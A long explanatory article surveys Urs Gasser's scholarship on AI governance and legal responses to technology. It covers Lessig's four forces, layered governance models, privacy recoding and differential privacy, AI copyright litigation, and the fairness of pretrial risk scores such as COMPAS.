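# Urs Gasser on AI, law and the digital transformation of legal systems

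## Who Urs Gasser is, and how he places law among the forces that govern technology

Urs Gasser is a legal scholar who studies how new technology changes law and how law can respond. His university page, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, lists a professorship at St. Gallen in Switzerland, followed by the executive directorship of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society from 2009 to 2021 and a professorship of practice at Harvard Law School from 2013. At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), he holds a chair in public policy, governance and innovative technology. He is also dean of its social sciences school and rector of the Hochschule für Politik, its school of politics. He sat on Angela Merkel's Digital Council and chairs an AI advisory panel for Thailand, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser* profile. He has written about AI in short texts and a few books,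 beginning with the essay *AI and the Law* in June 2017 and *A Layered Model for AI Governance* that November, the latter with the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida. A chapter on professional norms, with Carolyn Schmitt, followed in 2019. In 2024 he published *Guardrails*, a book with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, as well as a long survey chapter and a magazine essay. The most recent work is a short textbook, Gasser and Palfrey's *Advanced Introduction to Law and Digital Technologies* (2025), which argues that law and digital innovation have to develop together.

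Although Gasser is a lawyer, he treats law as only one of several forces that govern technology, and often not the first to take effect.

### Lessig's four forces

This way of thinking draws heavily on the work of Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar. His *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) names four forces that shape behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and code, by which he meant the design of a technology. Gasser showed Lessig's diagram twice in the slides for a December 2017 talk, *Re-Coding Privacy Law*.

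The four forces work by different means. Law works through penalties, which the state imposes after a violation if it catches the offender. Norms work through the disapproval of people whose opinion counts, and markets work through price. Code takes effect immediately, as a locked door keeps people out without a police officer present.

A facial-recognition system sold to police departments illustrates how these forces work (the example is not Lessig's or Gasser's). Law affects its use most visibly where a city bans its own agencies from using the technology, as several US cities have done. Norms affect it when engineers refuse to work on the product or residents criticize a police chief for buying it. Market prices determine whether a small-town department can afford it. Code affects it through the similarity score below which the software returns no match, a setting few people outside the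 company ever see. If the designers raise that score, officers stop seeing weak matches, even if the law would allow officers to use them.

Lessig added that legislators can work through the other three forces. They could tax the product, fund a campaign to change public opinion of it, or require a minimum similarity score by statute. Counting statutes will therefore understate law's influence, and a legal rule may be the reason for a design that seems to be the designers' choice alone.

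### The 2017 essay

Gasser opens *AI and the Law* by focusing on the narrower systems then entering schools, homes and hospitals, rather than on "superhuman killer robots". He argues that lawmakers should stop treating AI as a single technology. It is a collection of methods, including speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and robotics, and has no settled definition. Lawmakers should therefore look at what a given method does in a given use.

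That was sound advice for the AI of 2017, when a program that read CT scans did only that. It fits less well now that one company trains a general-purpose model and thousands of others put it to uses the maker never listed, because the maker has fixed much of the system's behaviour before anyone picks an application. Gasser has still kept his loose definition. In his 2024 chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, he takes the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, as a core with "a halo around it". He concedes that precise terms matter once a legislature starts writing rules, and cites the debate over how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, should define foundation models.

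If AI is many things, its legal problems will also differ in kind, and the essay separates the issues specific to one application from those that cut across all of them. How a self-driving car should weigh its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians is a road traffic problem that a transport ministry can handle alone. Whether people can find out why a machine decided against them matters in banks, hospitals and courts, and no single ministry is responsible for it. Gasser expected the answers to accumulate into a complex set of sector-specific norms that would vary between jurisdictions. They did vary, but his prediction about sectors was less accurate. By his own 2024 account, Britain, Japan and Switzerland went sector by sector, while the EU chose a "horizontal" law that covers nearly every use of AI, with sector rules added on top.

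Gasser says that law is only one important approach to governing AI, so lawmakers should consider everything in what he calls the governance toolbox. He also says that law, the rule of law and human rights "remain critical bodies of norms" however advanced the technology becomes. Law therefore has two roles. It is a tool that a government may choose to use, and it also helps set the limits within which anyone may use any tool. A company's ethics code can compete with a statute as a tool, but the company has to respect basic rights whatever its code permits. The essay doesn't distinguish between these two roles, which causes much of the later difficulty in his account.

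Gasser's last claim, which he hedges heavily, concerns the use of AI by courts and agencies themselves. He suggests that in the longer run this may oblige lawyers to reimagine the rule of law and to "re-code" law, or redesign it with technology as part of the remedy. But if AI can change what the rule of law means, then the rule of law is a less fixed standard for judging AI than the previous claim implied.

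### Who does what: hard law, soft law and the layers

The later texts explain in more detail how law works alongside the other forces. They distinguish hard law, meaning binding rules such as statutes, from soft law, meaning standards, ethics guidelines, checklists and best practices that are not binding by themselves. When Gasser wrote his chapter, Japan and Singapore relied mostly on soft law and the EU on hard law, but most countries mix the two. In the EU, the AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and the penalties for violations, while engineers on committees at two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, supply much of the detail through technical standards. A developer who follows those standards can be presumed to have met the Act's requirements. In *Governing AI With Intelligence*, his 2024 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser also describes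 legal norms that promote a technology and norms that even out gaps in information, alongside those that limit it.

None of this works unless people inside organisations carry it out. As evidence, Gasser cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on privacy in American and European companies, which predates the EU's current data protection law. It found that awareness, leadership support and professional culture were critical to how well firms protected privacy, whichever legal approach their country had chosen. He also cites Angela Huyue Zhang's study of China's strict rules on generative AI, which found a wide gap between the text and the authorities' willingness to enforce it. Both cases suggest that legislation alone doesn't determine what AI a country gets. However, the privacy research is about a related field, not AI, and neither case shows how much legislators should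 leave to soft law.

Gasser and Almeida had already drawn the division of labour as a diagram in 2017. They borrowed the idea from the internet, whose engineers manage complexity by splitting a system into layers that different people can work on separately. Their diagram puts three layers between AI applications and society. The technical layer at the bottom covers algorithms and data, along with principles such as accuracy and auditability. The ethical layer above it contains principles that apply to every type of AI. Their example is an insurer's program that violates equal treatment by charging some people more because of their age or gender. Law sits at the top, in a "social and legal" layer where governments create institutions and allocate responsibility. They mention Matthew Scherer's proposal for a body that would define AI, set up a certification process and exempt some research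 from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Legal rules can draw on principles from the two lower layers, and Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles in the near term and legislation on mature applications later. Events roughly followed that order. Gasser reported in 2024 that several hundred sets of ethics principles had come first, followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory interventions. Law is at the top of the diagram because it is the layer nearest to society, not because it is supreme. Existing laws, "particularly human rights", come closer to being supreme, since Gasser and Almeida place them outside the diagram and say any such model must operate within them.

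### Norms from below

Professional norms are the soft law closest to the people who build AI. They include the best practices of engineering associations such as the IEEE and the unwritten sense of what a decent engineer would refuse to do. Gasser and Schmitt examined these norms in their chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and give a short summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*. They hope for a "bottom-up" supply of norms that fit their context and can contribute to various ways of holding AI developers accountable.

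A statute may say only that a developer must take reasonable care, which leaves a judge to find out what careful developers do. The judge can find an answer in a professional code written by people who know the work, so a norm that was not binding can determine the outcome of a lawsuit. Sharma (2025) recounts a similar possibility raised by the legal scholar Bryan Choi, that courts could treat software engineers as professionals who can commit malpractice.

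Gasser and Schmitt nonetheless say that professional norms can play only a limited role and are "certainly not sufficient". They refer back to the layered model, in which such norms could fill only part of the structure. A comparison with medicine, the usual model for a profession that regulates itself, helps explain their caution. Doctors owe a duty to the patient, inherit a long tradition of shared norms, and can lose their licence. AI developers have no comparable common aim or duty to the people their systems affect. They also lack tested methods for turning principles into design decisions, and no strong body can discipline them.

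Who holds power inside a company also matters. Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, credits employee protest with successes such as the cancellation of Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. He finds that such wins have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that rule out cancellation under pressure from workers. These contracts use law to weaken a norm. Sharma concludes that culture change from below needs the support of self-governing institutions, and argues for making AI engineering a true profession. This goes further than Gasser and Schmitt's summary, though it starts from much the same diagnosis.

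### When the forces conflict

The contract clause raises an objection to the whole approach. Suppose residents object to facial recognition, the police want to buy it, the software works and no statute forbids the sale. Lessig's list identifies the forces acting on the decision but gives no basis for deciding which should prevail, and adding more instruments to the toolbox does not provide one.

Gasser treats this question most fully in the 2024 chapter, where he mostly declines to rank anything. He describes AI governance as "polycentric", the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's term for arrangements with many centres of decision and no final authority over them all. The broad patterns he finds in the rules, such as protecting rights and fostering innovation, coexist without a hierarchy, and he compares the field to a tropical garden. He writes that people choosing among the tools should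 consider legitimacy, accountability and fairness as well as efficacy and efficiency. These criteria are sensible, but they can conflict just as the forces do. For example, a quick deal between a vendor and a police department may be efficient but have very little legitimacy.

He defends this restraint by saying that his aim is descriptive and that detailed prescriptions would be premature while so little evidence exists about what works. That is a fair reason for not recommending, for example, sandboxes over audits. It is a weaker reason for not saying which forces should take priority, because evidence about what works cannot settle whether a community's objection should count for more than a buyer's wishes. He is blunter about which forces win in practice. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, he writes that governance largely follows the path that realpolitik, the dominant political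 economy and powerful incumbents allow, and he wants people to think beyond those limits.

Other scholars are more critical of non-binding governance. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that international AI governance has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority or hierarchical coordination, and that repeated urgent appeals without enforcement weaken the credibility of the norms themselves. He distinguishes these from soft law that advances step by step towards binding rules. According to the annotated bibliography in C4E Journal's *II. Frameworks & Modes*, Paul Nemitz asked in 2018 which problems of AI society can in good conscience be left to ethics, and which need enforceable rules with the legitimacy of a democratic process.

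Gasser's treatment of human rights offers the beginnings of an answer to Nemitz. If the facial-recognition system misidentifies one ethnic group far more often than others, and people lose their liberty as a result, a right is at stake and neither the price nor the vendor's ethics code should decide the matter. This is an inference from his 2017 framework, and he does not state it as a rule of priority. The results would also differ between legal systems because, as Gasser observes, their commitment to individual rights varies greatly, even among democracies. When no right is at stake, he leaves the choice to those who govern and notes that they often have considerable leeway.

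## How legal systems respond to a new technology

Legal systems tend to be slow to use the leeway they have. When a new technology causes trouble, judges and officials first try existing rules and only sometimes change them. Gasser described these patterns in *Recoding Privacy Law* (2016), his introduction to a Harvard Law Review Forum series, and restated them in a later chapter, *Futuring Digital Privacy*.

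Both texts are about privacy, an area where law has long responded to new technology. Portable cameras and the sensationalist press prompted Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write *The Right to Privacy* in 1890, and government computers helped bring about the first data protection laws in the 1970s. Gasser complains that lawmakers have mostly treated technology as a threat for law to hold back. He distinguishes three types of legal response, which often overlap in practice.

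### From old rules to new ones

Legal systems usually respond first by subsumption, which means applying an existing rule, unchanged, to the new facts. Gasser's example is how American courts have relied on late nineteenth-century ideas of privacy when applying privacy torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) to companies such as Google. In *Boring v. Google* (2010), a case he cites, a Pennsylvania couple sued after a Street View car came up their private road and photographed their house. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit let them pursue a trespass claim but rejected the privacy claims, because a view of a house from its driveway would not seriously offend a reasonable person.

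That is a sensible reading of the tort, but it also shows where subsumption fails. The test applies to a single intrusion, while digital harms are often, as Gasser puts it, cumulative, long-term and immaterial. A thousand harmless records about one person can add up to something that person would mind very much, even though no single record would meet the test.

When courts or legislators decide that the old rule doesn't cover the problem, they may upgrade it with a new precedent or an amendment, which Gasser calls gradual innovation. One of his examples is a 2006 proposal by the legal scholar Sarah Ludington for a new tort, the misuse of personal information by data traders. It would have given people another ground for suing without changing the rest of the system, which still depends on individuals to protect their own data. Someone whose records a broker had sold would have to discover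 the sale and then pay for a lawsuit, and Gasser notes that predictive analytics makes it hard for people even to understand how others use their data.

A paradigm shift replaces the legal approach itself. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that online companies become "information fiduciaries", owing their users duties of loyalty and care like those a doctor owes a patient. Companies that accepted the duties would receive legal immunity in return, and users would have less need to police every use of their data. Reforms this large often never get started, because they need a political majority and, in this case, companies willing to sign up. The fiduciary model is also weakened by the fact that online companies earn advertising money by keeping users on their services, an incentive that doctors don't have.

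Gasser offers no test for when subsumption has stopped working, and whether a change counts as an upgrade or a paradigm shift depends on what one considers the core of the old approach. His scheme is therefore more useful for describing a reform than for deciding whether it is needed.

### Recoding

Gasser finds recoding, which makes technology part of the remedy, the most promising paradigm shift. Its forerunners are the privacy-enhancing technologies that researchers began developing in the 1970s, such as tools that let a system work while collecting less personal data. Privacy by design followed in the 1990s. Under this approach, engineers build privacy into a system's architecture from the start. The EU wrote the approach into Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law.

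Recoding goes further, because lawyers and engineers would write the legal standard together. Privacy rules have long relied on de-identification, which usually means removing names and other identifiers. That works badly once there is enough other data to match the records back to people. Even the confidential answers behind US census tables have proved vulnerable to reconstruction. Gasser suggests that legal standards describe the intended privacy goal in technically robust terms. His main example is differential privacy, which the Census Bureau adopted for its 2020 count.

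The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a database and publishes statistics from it. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

An agency usually achieves this by adding random noise to its figures. A smaller ε requires more noise and reveals less about whether any given person is in the data. One person's record can make a given result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 20 times as likely when ε is 3.

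A regulator can check a method of releasing data against that inequality, which is far more precise than a word like "anonymous". But somebody still has to choose ε, and that is a political decision because it trades the privacy of the people counted against the accuracy of figures that others rely on. The guarantee also limits only what a release reveals about one person's record, so a study could satisfy it and still support unwelcome conclusions about a whole group.

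Other tools change what the parties need to share. Secure multiparty computation lets several employers calculate a pay gap across all their staff without showing one another their payrolls, and researchers have already used it this way.

Gasser expects recoding the law to take a long time because of economic and geopolitical obstacles, and he wants technologists and lawyers to learn each other's methods. He also gives law a larger part here than in his AI writings, saying it can play "the leading role in directing and coordinating" a mixed regime of technology, markets and norms.

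### Data protection law and AI training

AI puts particular strain on two established principles of data protection. Purpose limitation, as the GDPR defines it, requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows the organisation to process only the data those purposes require. Both principles work best when the organisation knows, at the time of collection, what the data is for.

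Purpose limitation is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model because the developer often doesn't know what the data will be used for. The developer trains the model on text that people posted for their own reasons, such as a question about a rash on a health forum, and customers may later use the model for things nobody had planned. Data minimisation has a similar weakness, because a developer whose stated purpose is to build a capable model can argue that almost any data is necessary. A regulator can still apply both principles to training, but a loose reading excludes very little data and a strict one could prohibit much of what developers now do.

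One response, urged by some of the scholars Gasser cites, is to regulate what organisations infer from data as well as what they collect. Regulators would then step in once the use is known. Gasser also points to research on deleting one person's records from a trained model, which would be a technical way to carry out a legal right. In his 2024 chapter, he calls the effects of European data protection law on AI contested, although some studies suggest that strict enforcement has shaped research and innovation.

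### Constraining, enabling and levelling

The three patterns describe how far the law changes. Gasser also classifies rules by their effect on a technology, using a scheme that dates from a 2007 essay he wrote with Herbert Burkert. Constraining norms limit the development or use of a technology. Enabling norms permit or promote it. An earlier example is the "safe harbour" rules that shielded online platforms from liability. Levelling norms reduce imbalances of information or power. The table gives the main instruments he lists for AI under each type, with an example from his chapter and what has happened to it since.

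| Function | Instrument | Example | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining | Prohibitions | Banned practices in the EU AI Act | Became law in 2024 |
| Constraining | Obligations before sale | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | Became law in 2024; under revision since 2025 |
| Constraining | Certification and registration | AI Act assessments and EU database | Became law in 2024; under revision since 2025 |
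| Enabling | Funding and subsidies | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Enabling | Capacity building | Help for small developers in the same order | Ended with the order |
| Enabling | Sandboxes | Brazil's AI bill | Passed the Senate in December 2024 |
| Levelling | Transparency | Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Died with the parliamentary session in January 2025 |
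| Levelling | Education and training | Training programmes in Biden's order | Ended with the order |

Audits, oversight bodies and penalties can support all three functions, so Gasser lists them separately.

Gasser dated his manuscript March 2024. Ten months later, both of the levelling examples in the table and two of the three enabling ones had lost their legal basis or any prospect of gaining one. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which he had cited as part of the EU's broad approach. These changes show how much the content of the toolbox depends on who is in office, but they don't undermine the classification, which would fit any set of laws.

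Gasser's evidence on how countries use these functions comes from a September 2023 manuscript he wrote with Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider. They mapped several hundred AI laws and regulations in the United States and Europe over seven years, including proposals that legislators had rejected, and looked at their functions. Both the United States and Europe used a mix of functions, but American measures leaned more towards enabling. The chapter doesn't give the size of this difference or separate enacted laws from rejected proposals.

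The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* cites a count of 1,136 AI-related bills in the United States in 2025, of which 136 became law. A sample with many proposals reflects what legislators wanted to be seen doing, which may differ from the law that companies face.

Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) sorted rules by a different principle and got a different picture. In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, they analysed 129 items from Europe, the United States and Canada and found that the rules used transparency as a central means of reducing harm, through six kinds of mandate that included audits, disclosures and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). In Gasser's terms, this looks like a shared reliance on levelling norms. But their category of transparency mandates is broad, and Gasser would class an assessment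 that a company must pass before selling a product as a constraint.

Later events fit the transatlantic contrast reasonably well. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, contrast the EU's comprehensive framework with a piecemeal and voluntary federal approach in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis covering events to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals on advanced AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. These findings show that American legislators constrain AI less, but not that they enable it more, since defeating a proposed ban does not provide money, training or legal protection.

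### Rights, processes and institutions

Some responses to technology create something the legal system did not have before. Gasser sorts these innovations into three kinds and gives an internet example of each. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, was a new institution. Online dispute resolution was a new process that lets a buyer and a seller in different countries settle a dispute without going to court. The right to be forgotten was a new right that lets people in the EU ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Gasser acknowledges that protecting one person's privacy in this way reduces other people's freedom of expression.

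In AI, most public attention has gone to institutions. A review that Gasser cites found proposals for seven types of international body, with tasks ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. He sees only traces of innovation in the individual rules of large projects such as the AI Act.

Gasser and Palfrey organise their 2025 textbook around the same division, with chapters on rights, processes and institutions and a further one on methods. They claim that digital innovation must evolve in step with law, which places a demand on innovators as well as legislators. In an endorsement for the publisher, the legal scholar Martha Minow values the book most for showing how rights, processes and institutions reflect political dynamics as well as policy priorities. If they do, a legal innovation is a political choice as well as a technical repair.

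### Copyright as a worked example

The dispute over AI training and copyright shows all three patterns, though the example is this reference's own, not Gasser's. It began with subsumption, as American judges had to decide whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. They weigh the factors Congress wrote into law in 1976, which are the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. ROSS Intelligence had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which had also heard *Boring v. Google*, held that this was not fair use.

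*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, leaving the question of generative AI open. Two judges in California had found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, although one of them said that such copying would often be illegal. Courts can evidently apply old rules to the new facts, but they have not yet given developers or authors a settled answer.

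Gradual innovation would keep fair use and change the rules around it. The TRAIN Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in January 2026, takes this approach. According to The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, it would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer trained on their works subpoena the relevant training records. If the developer failed to comply, the law would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise. In Gasser's other classification this is a levelling norm, because only the developer now knows what went into the model. The bill would help copyright owners prove copying but wouldn't settle whether the copying was lawful.

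It would be a paradigm shift if Congress let developers train on any published work and made them pay into a fund for authors. Authors would receive an income but could no longer refuse. The EU already has a version of recoding. Its 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their online works from general text and data mining by machine-readable means, which gives a technical signal legal force. In practice, a notice on an author's own website doesn't carry over to copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

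### The case for leaving the law alone

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, argues that general rules, such as those on negligence, fraud and contract, are already suited to new technology, and that judges should adapt them case by case. In Dickinson's view, legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

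His historical example is the elevator. American courts mostly treated early accidents as they would any other danger, by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added their own rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles per hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

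Dickinson gives a persuasive example of subsumption by making the same argument about chatbots that invent damaging claims about real people. Liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and has never required that a person compose the words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied defamation law to a phone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI developer could likewise be liable for a defective design, or for leaving a false statement in place after learning of it.

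Dickinson argues that new statutes bring their own dangers because legislators lack the local and often unspoken knowledge that good rules require, large companies shape the rules in their own favour, and outdated statutes are hard to repeal. Gasser accepts much of the point about knowledge and writes that lawmakers choosing specific instruments "often fly in the dark". He concludes that they should build evaluation and learning into the rules, while Dickinson concludes that they should usually hold back. What happened to the measures in Gasser's chapter fits Dickinson's worry about repeal less well, though an executive order and an unpassed bill are easier to drop than a statute. A legislature can also change an enacted law before it takes effect, as Colorado's did when it postponed the state's AI Act in 2025.

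Gasser and Dickinson disagree less than they first appear to about whether subsumption ever fails. Dickinson says that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, though he thinks it seldom requires a change in the substance of the law. He also admits that negligence law struggles when a self-driving car swerves and nobody can trace the fault to a particular design choice. One remedy he considers is strict liability, under which the maker pays without proof of fault. American courts developed strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, partly because injured people found negligence so hard to prove. Gasser would call that gradual innovation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether judges or legislators should innovate, and how soon.

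Dickinson's examples also favor his argument, because a libel, a car crash and a deceptive website each leave an identifiable victim with someone to sue. Cumulative losses of privacy often leave no such victim, and a lawsuit after the event cannot make a company test its product before release. Dickinson recommends private insurance for some losses that can't be attributed to a wrongdoer. Insurance can pay for a broken leg, but it does little for a job applicant who never learns that a program ranked her last.

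In 1902 New York's highest court declined to adapt the old rules to protect a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertising posters without her consent. The court found no right of privacy in existing law and said the legislature could create one. The legislature did so the following year, in a short statute that covers only the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade.

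## AI inside courts, public agencies and legal practice

Courts and public agencies also use AI, and some governments now require it. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, cites Italy as a prime example because its Law 132/2025 expressly directs public authorities to use AI to increase efficiency. Germany's interior ministry is introducing AI-based legal reviews with help from law professor Björn Steinrötter. In the University of Potsdam's *Navigating the Bureaucratic Jungle with Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), he discusses how legal technology can speed up slow planning and approval procedures.

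Gasser suggested in 2017 that such uses might change the rule of law. He returned to the subject in a 2025 essay for the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tracks emerging science. In GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, he writes that legal systems will have to rethink how they interpret doctrines in "data-driven contexts" and how they preserve due process and contestability when decisions are automated. He also asks how governments might use AI "carefully and deliberately" to strengthen the rule of law, which he sees as under strain in many parts of the world.

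This is a research programme. Gasser doesn't describe any court or agency that uses AI, and he doesn't say which decisions should stay with people. His most specific text on courts is an open letter he signed in 2017 about risk scores.

### Contesting an automated decision

Due process means, roughly, that the state must tell a person the case against her, hear her answer and decide impartially before it takes something important from her. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision afterwards and have someone review it.

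Suppose an agency stops a woman's disability benefit because a program has classed her as fit for work. She would need her file to show that the program used the wrong medical record, and the program's error rates to show that it is unreliable for people with her condition. If she accepted the prediction but argued that "fit for work" means something else in law, she would need to know what the program measured, and she would need a reviewer with the authority to interpret the statute. A letter containing only a score would not help her make any of these arguments.

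European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions "based solely on automated processing", including, in many cases, a right to human review. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits score that officials almost always follow. The essay doesn't discuss the case, but the ruling shows how a court can reinterpret a doctrine for a data-driven setting.

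The court went further in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

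The AI tools that judges themselves use raise the same problem. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on the right to an explanation in the EU, Brazil and China, warns that litigants may be unable to contest important evidence or legal arguments if nobody explains how a court's AI works and how the judge used it.

### The Massachusetts letters

In October 2017, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would have required courts to use a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Such a tool uses facts about a defendant to calculate a score for risks such as committing a new offence. Gasser and ten other Harvard and MIT researchers responded with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that these tools might sometimes improve on existing practice, but found the bill cursory,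 with a single sentence on eliminating bias.

They wanted the state to compare each tool's predictions with what defendants in that jurisdiction later did, measure errors by race and gender, and let an independent group check the results. They also wanted rules for facts that act as proxies for race or class, such as whether someone has stable housing. A tool should separate different risks, because a defendant who may miss a hearing through mental illness does not pose the same danger as a violent one. They pointed out that the score at which someone becomes "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math".

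On procurement, the letter draws on the experience of American towns that bought electronic voting machines after the disputed 2000 election. Nearly twenty years later, many were still tied to vendors whose machines were unreliable and who used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits. Gasser and his colleagues therefore saw strong arguments for developing risk tools publicly. They called decisions about confinement "non-delegable" and opposed any aid that the state could not audit and improve. But they didn't say how closely a judge may follow a score before she in effect delegates the decision, a question that later arose for lenders in the SCHUFA judgment.

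In February 2018, while legislators were reconciling the House and Senate bills, Gasser and most of the same group wrote again. Both bills contained provisions on risk tools, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). The second letter, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues' *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, advised against any mandate to adopt them, partly because institutional inertia could make a tool hard to abandon. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) later reported a more critical statement by a larger group of 27 researchers, including Martha Minow and Jonathan Zittrain, a signatory of both Massachusetts letters. According to the statement, pretrial risk tools had serious technical flaws, and no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

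### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

Gasser observes in the GESDA essay that the many legal and philosophical notions of fairness, from equal treatment to equity of outcomes, cannot all be put into practice at once in an AI system. For risk scores, part of this claim is a theorem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

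FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool labelled low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high-risk.

The identity comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a fraction 1−FNR of those who reoffend. These people make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the number who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

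In a hypothetical example not drawn from Chouldechova's data, two groups of 1,000 people both have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
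| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in the two groups, yet someone in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to receive one. If a better tool raised the positive predictive value to 95 per cent and cut the false negative rate to 5 per cent, the gap would narrow, but the false positive rates would be 5 per cent in group A and 1.25 per cent in the other group, still a ratio of four to one. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

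Legislators therefore have to choose what to equalise. A judge has reason to want the same label to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent while still catching the same 160 people would equalise the rates, but it would also wrongly flag 160 others, and a high-risk label in that group would be right only half the time. Setting a different cut-off for each group means treating people with the same score differently because of their group, which is very hard to defend under American law when the groups are racial.

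Legislators can also change what happens to people labeled high-risk. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants a short penalty and high-risk defendants a long one. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the gap between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a ten-month gap, the average penalties for the groups in the table would differ by a month and a half. If people with high scores got help getting to court instead of being jailed, the same errors would do much less harm.

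The 2017 letter described the trade-off as one between fairness and accuracy. That is less precise than Chouldechova's result, which concerns conflicts between different measures of fairness. Neither the letter nor Gasser's essay ranks these measures, and the essay leaves the role of law in settling such conflicts as a research question. If a legislature adopts a tool without settling the conflict, whoever sets the cut-off decides it instead.

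### COMPAS as a test

COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, is among the best documented systems of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked them against reoffending over the following two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, while Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

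Both sides were right about the figures. Chouldechova re-examined 6,150 of the defendants and found recorded reoffending rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. Raising the cut-off, as some of ProPublica's critics suggested, still left a significant imbalance. The recorded rates also depend on whom the police arrest, so they may reflect unequal policing.

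These scores are more than a decade old and come from one county. Comparable figures for newer systems are hard to find. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026) surveyed research on tools including AI and found that rigorous evaluation remains scarce despite significant investment. The checks that Gasser and his colleagues requested in 2017 would have supplied some of the missing evidence.

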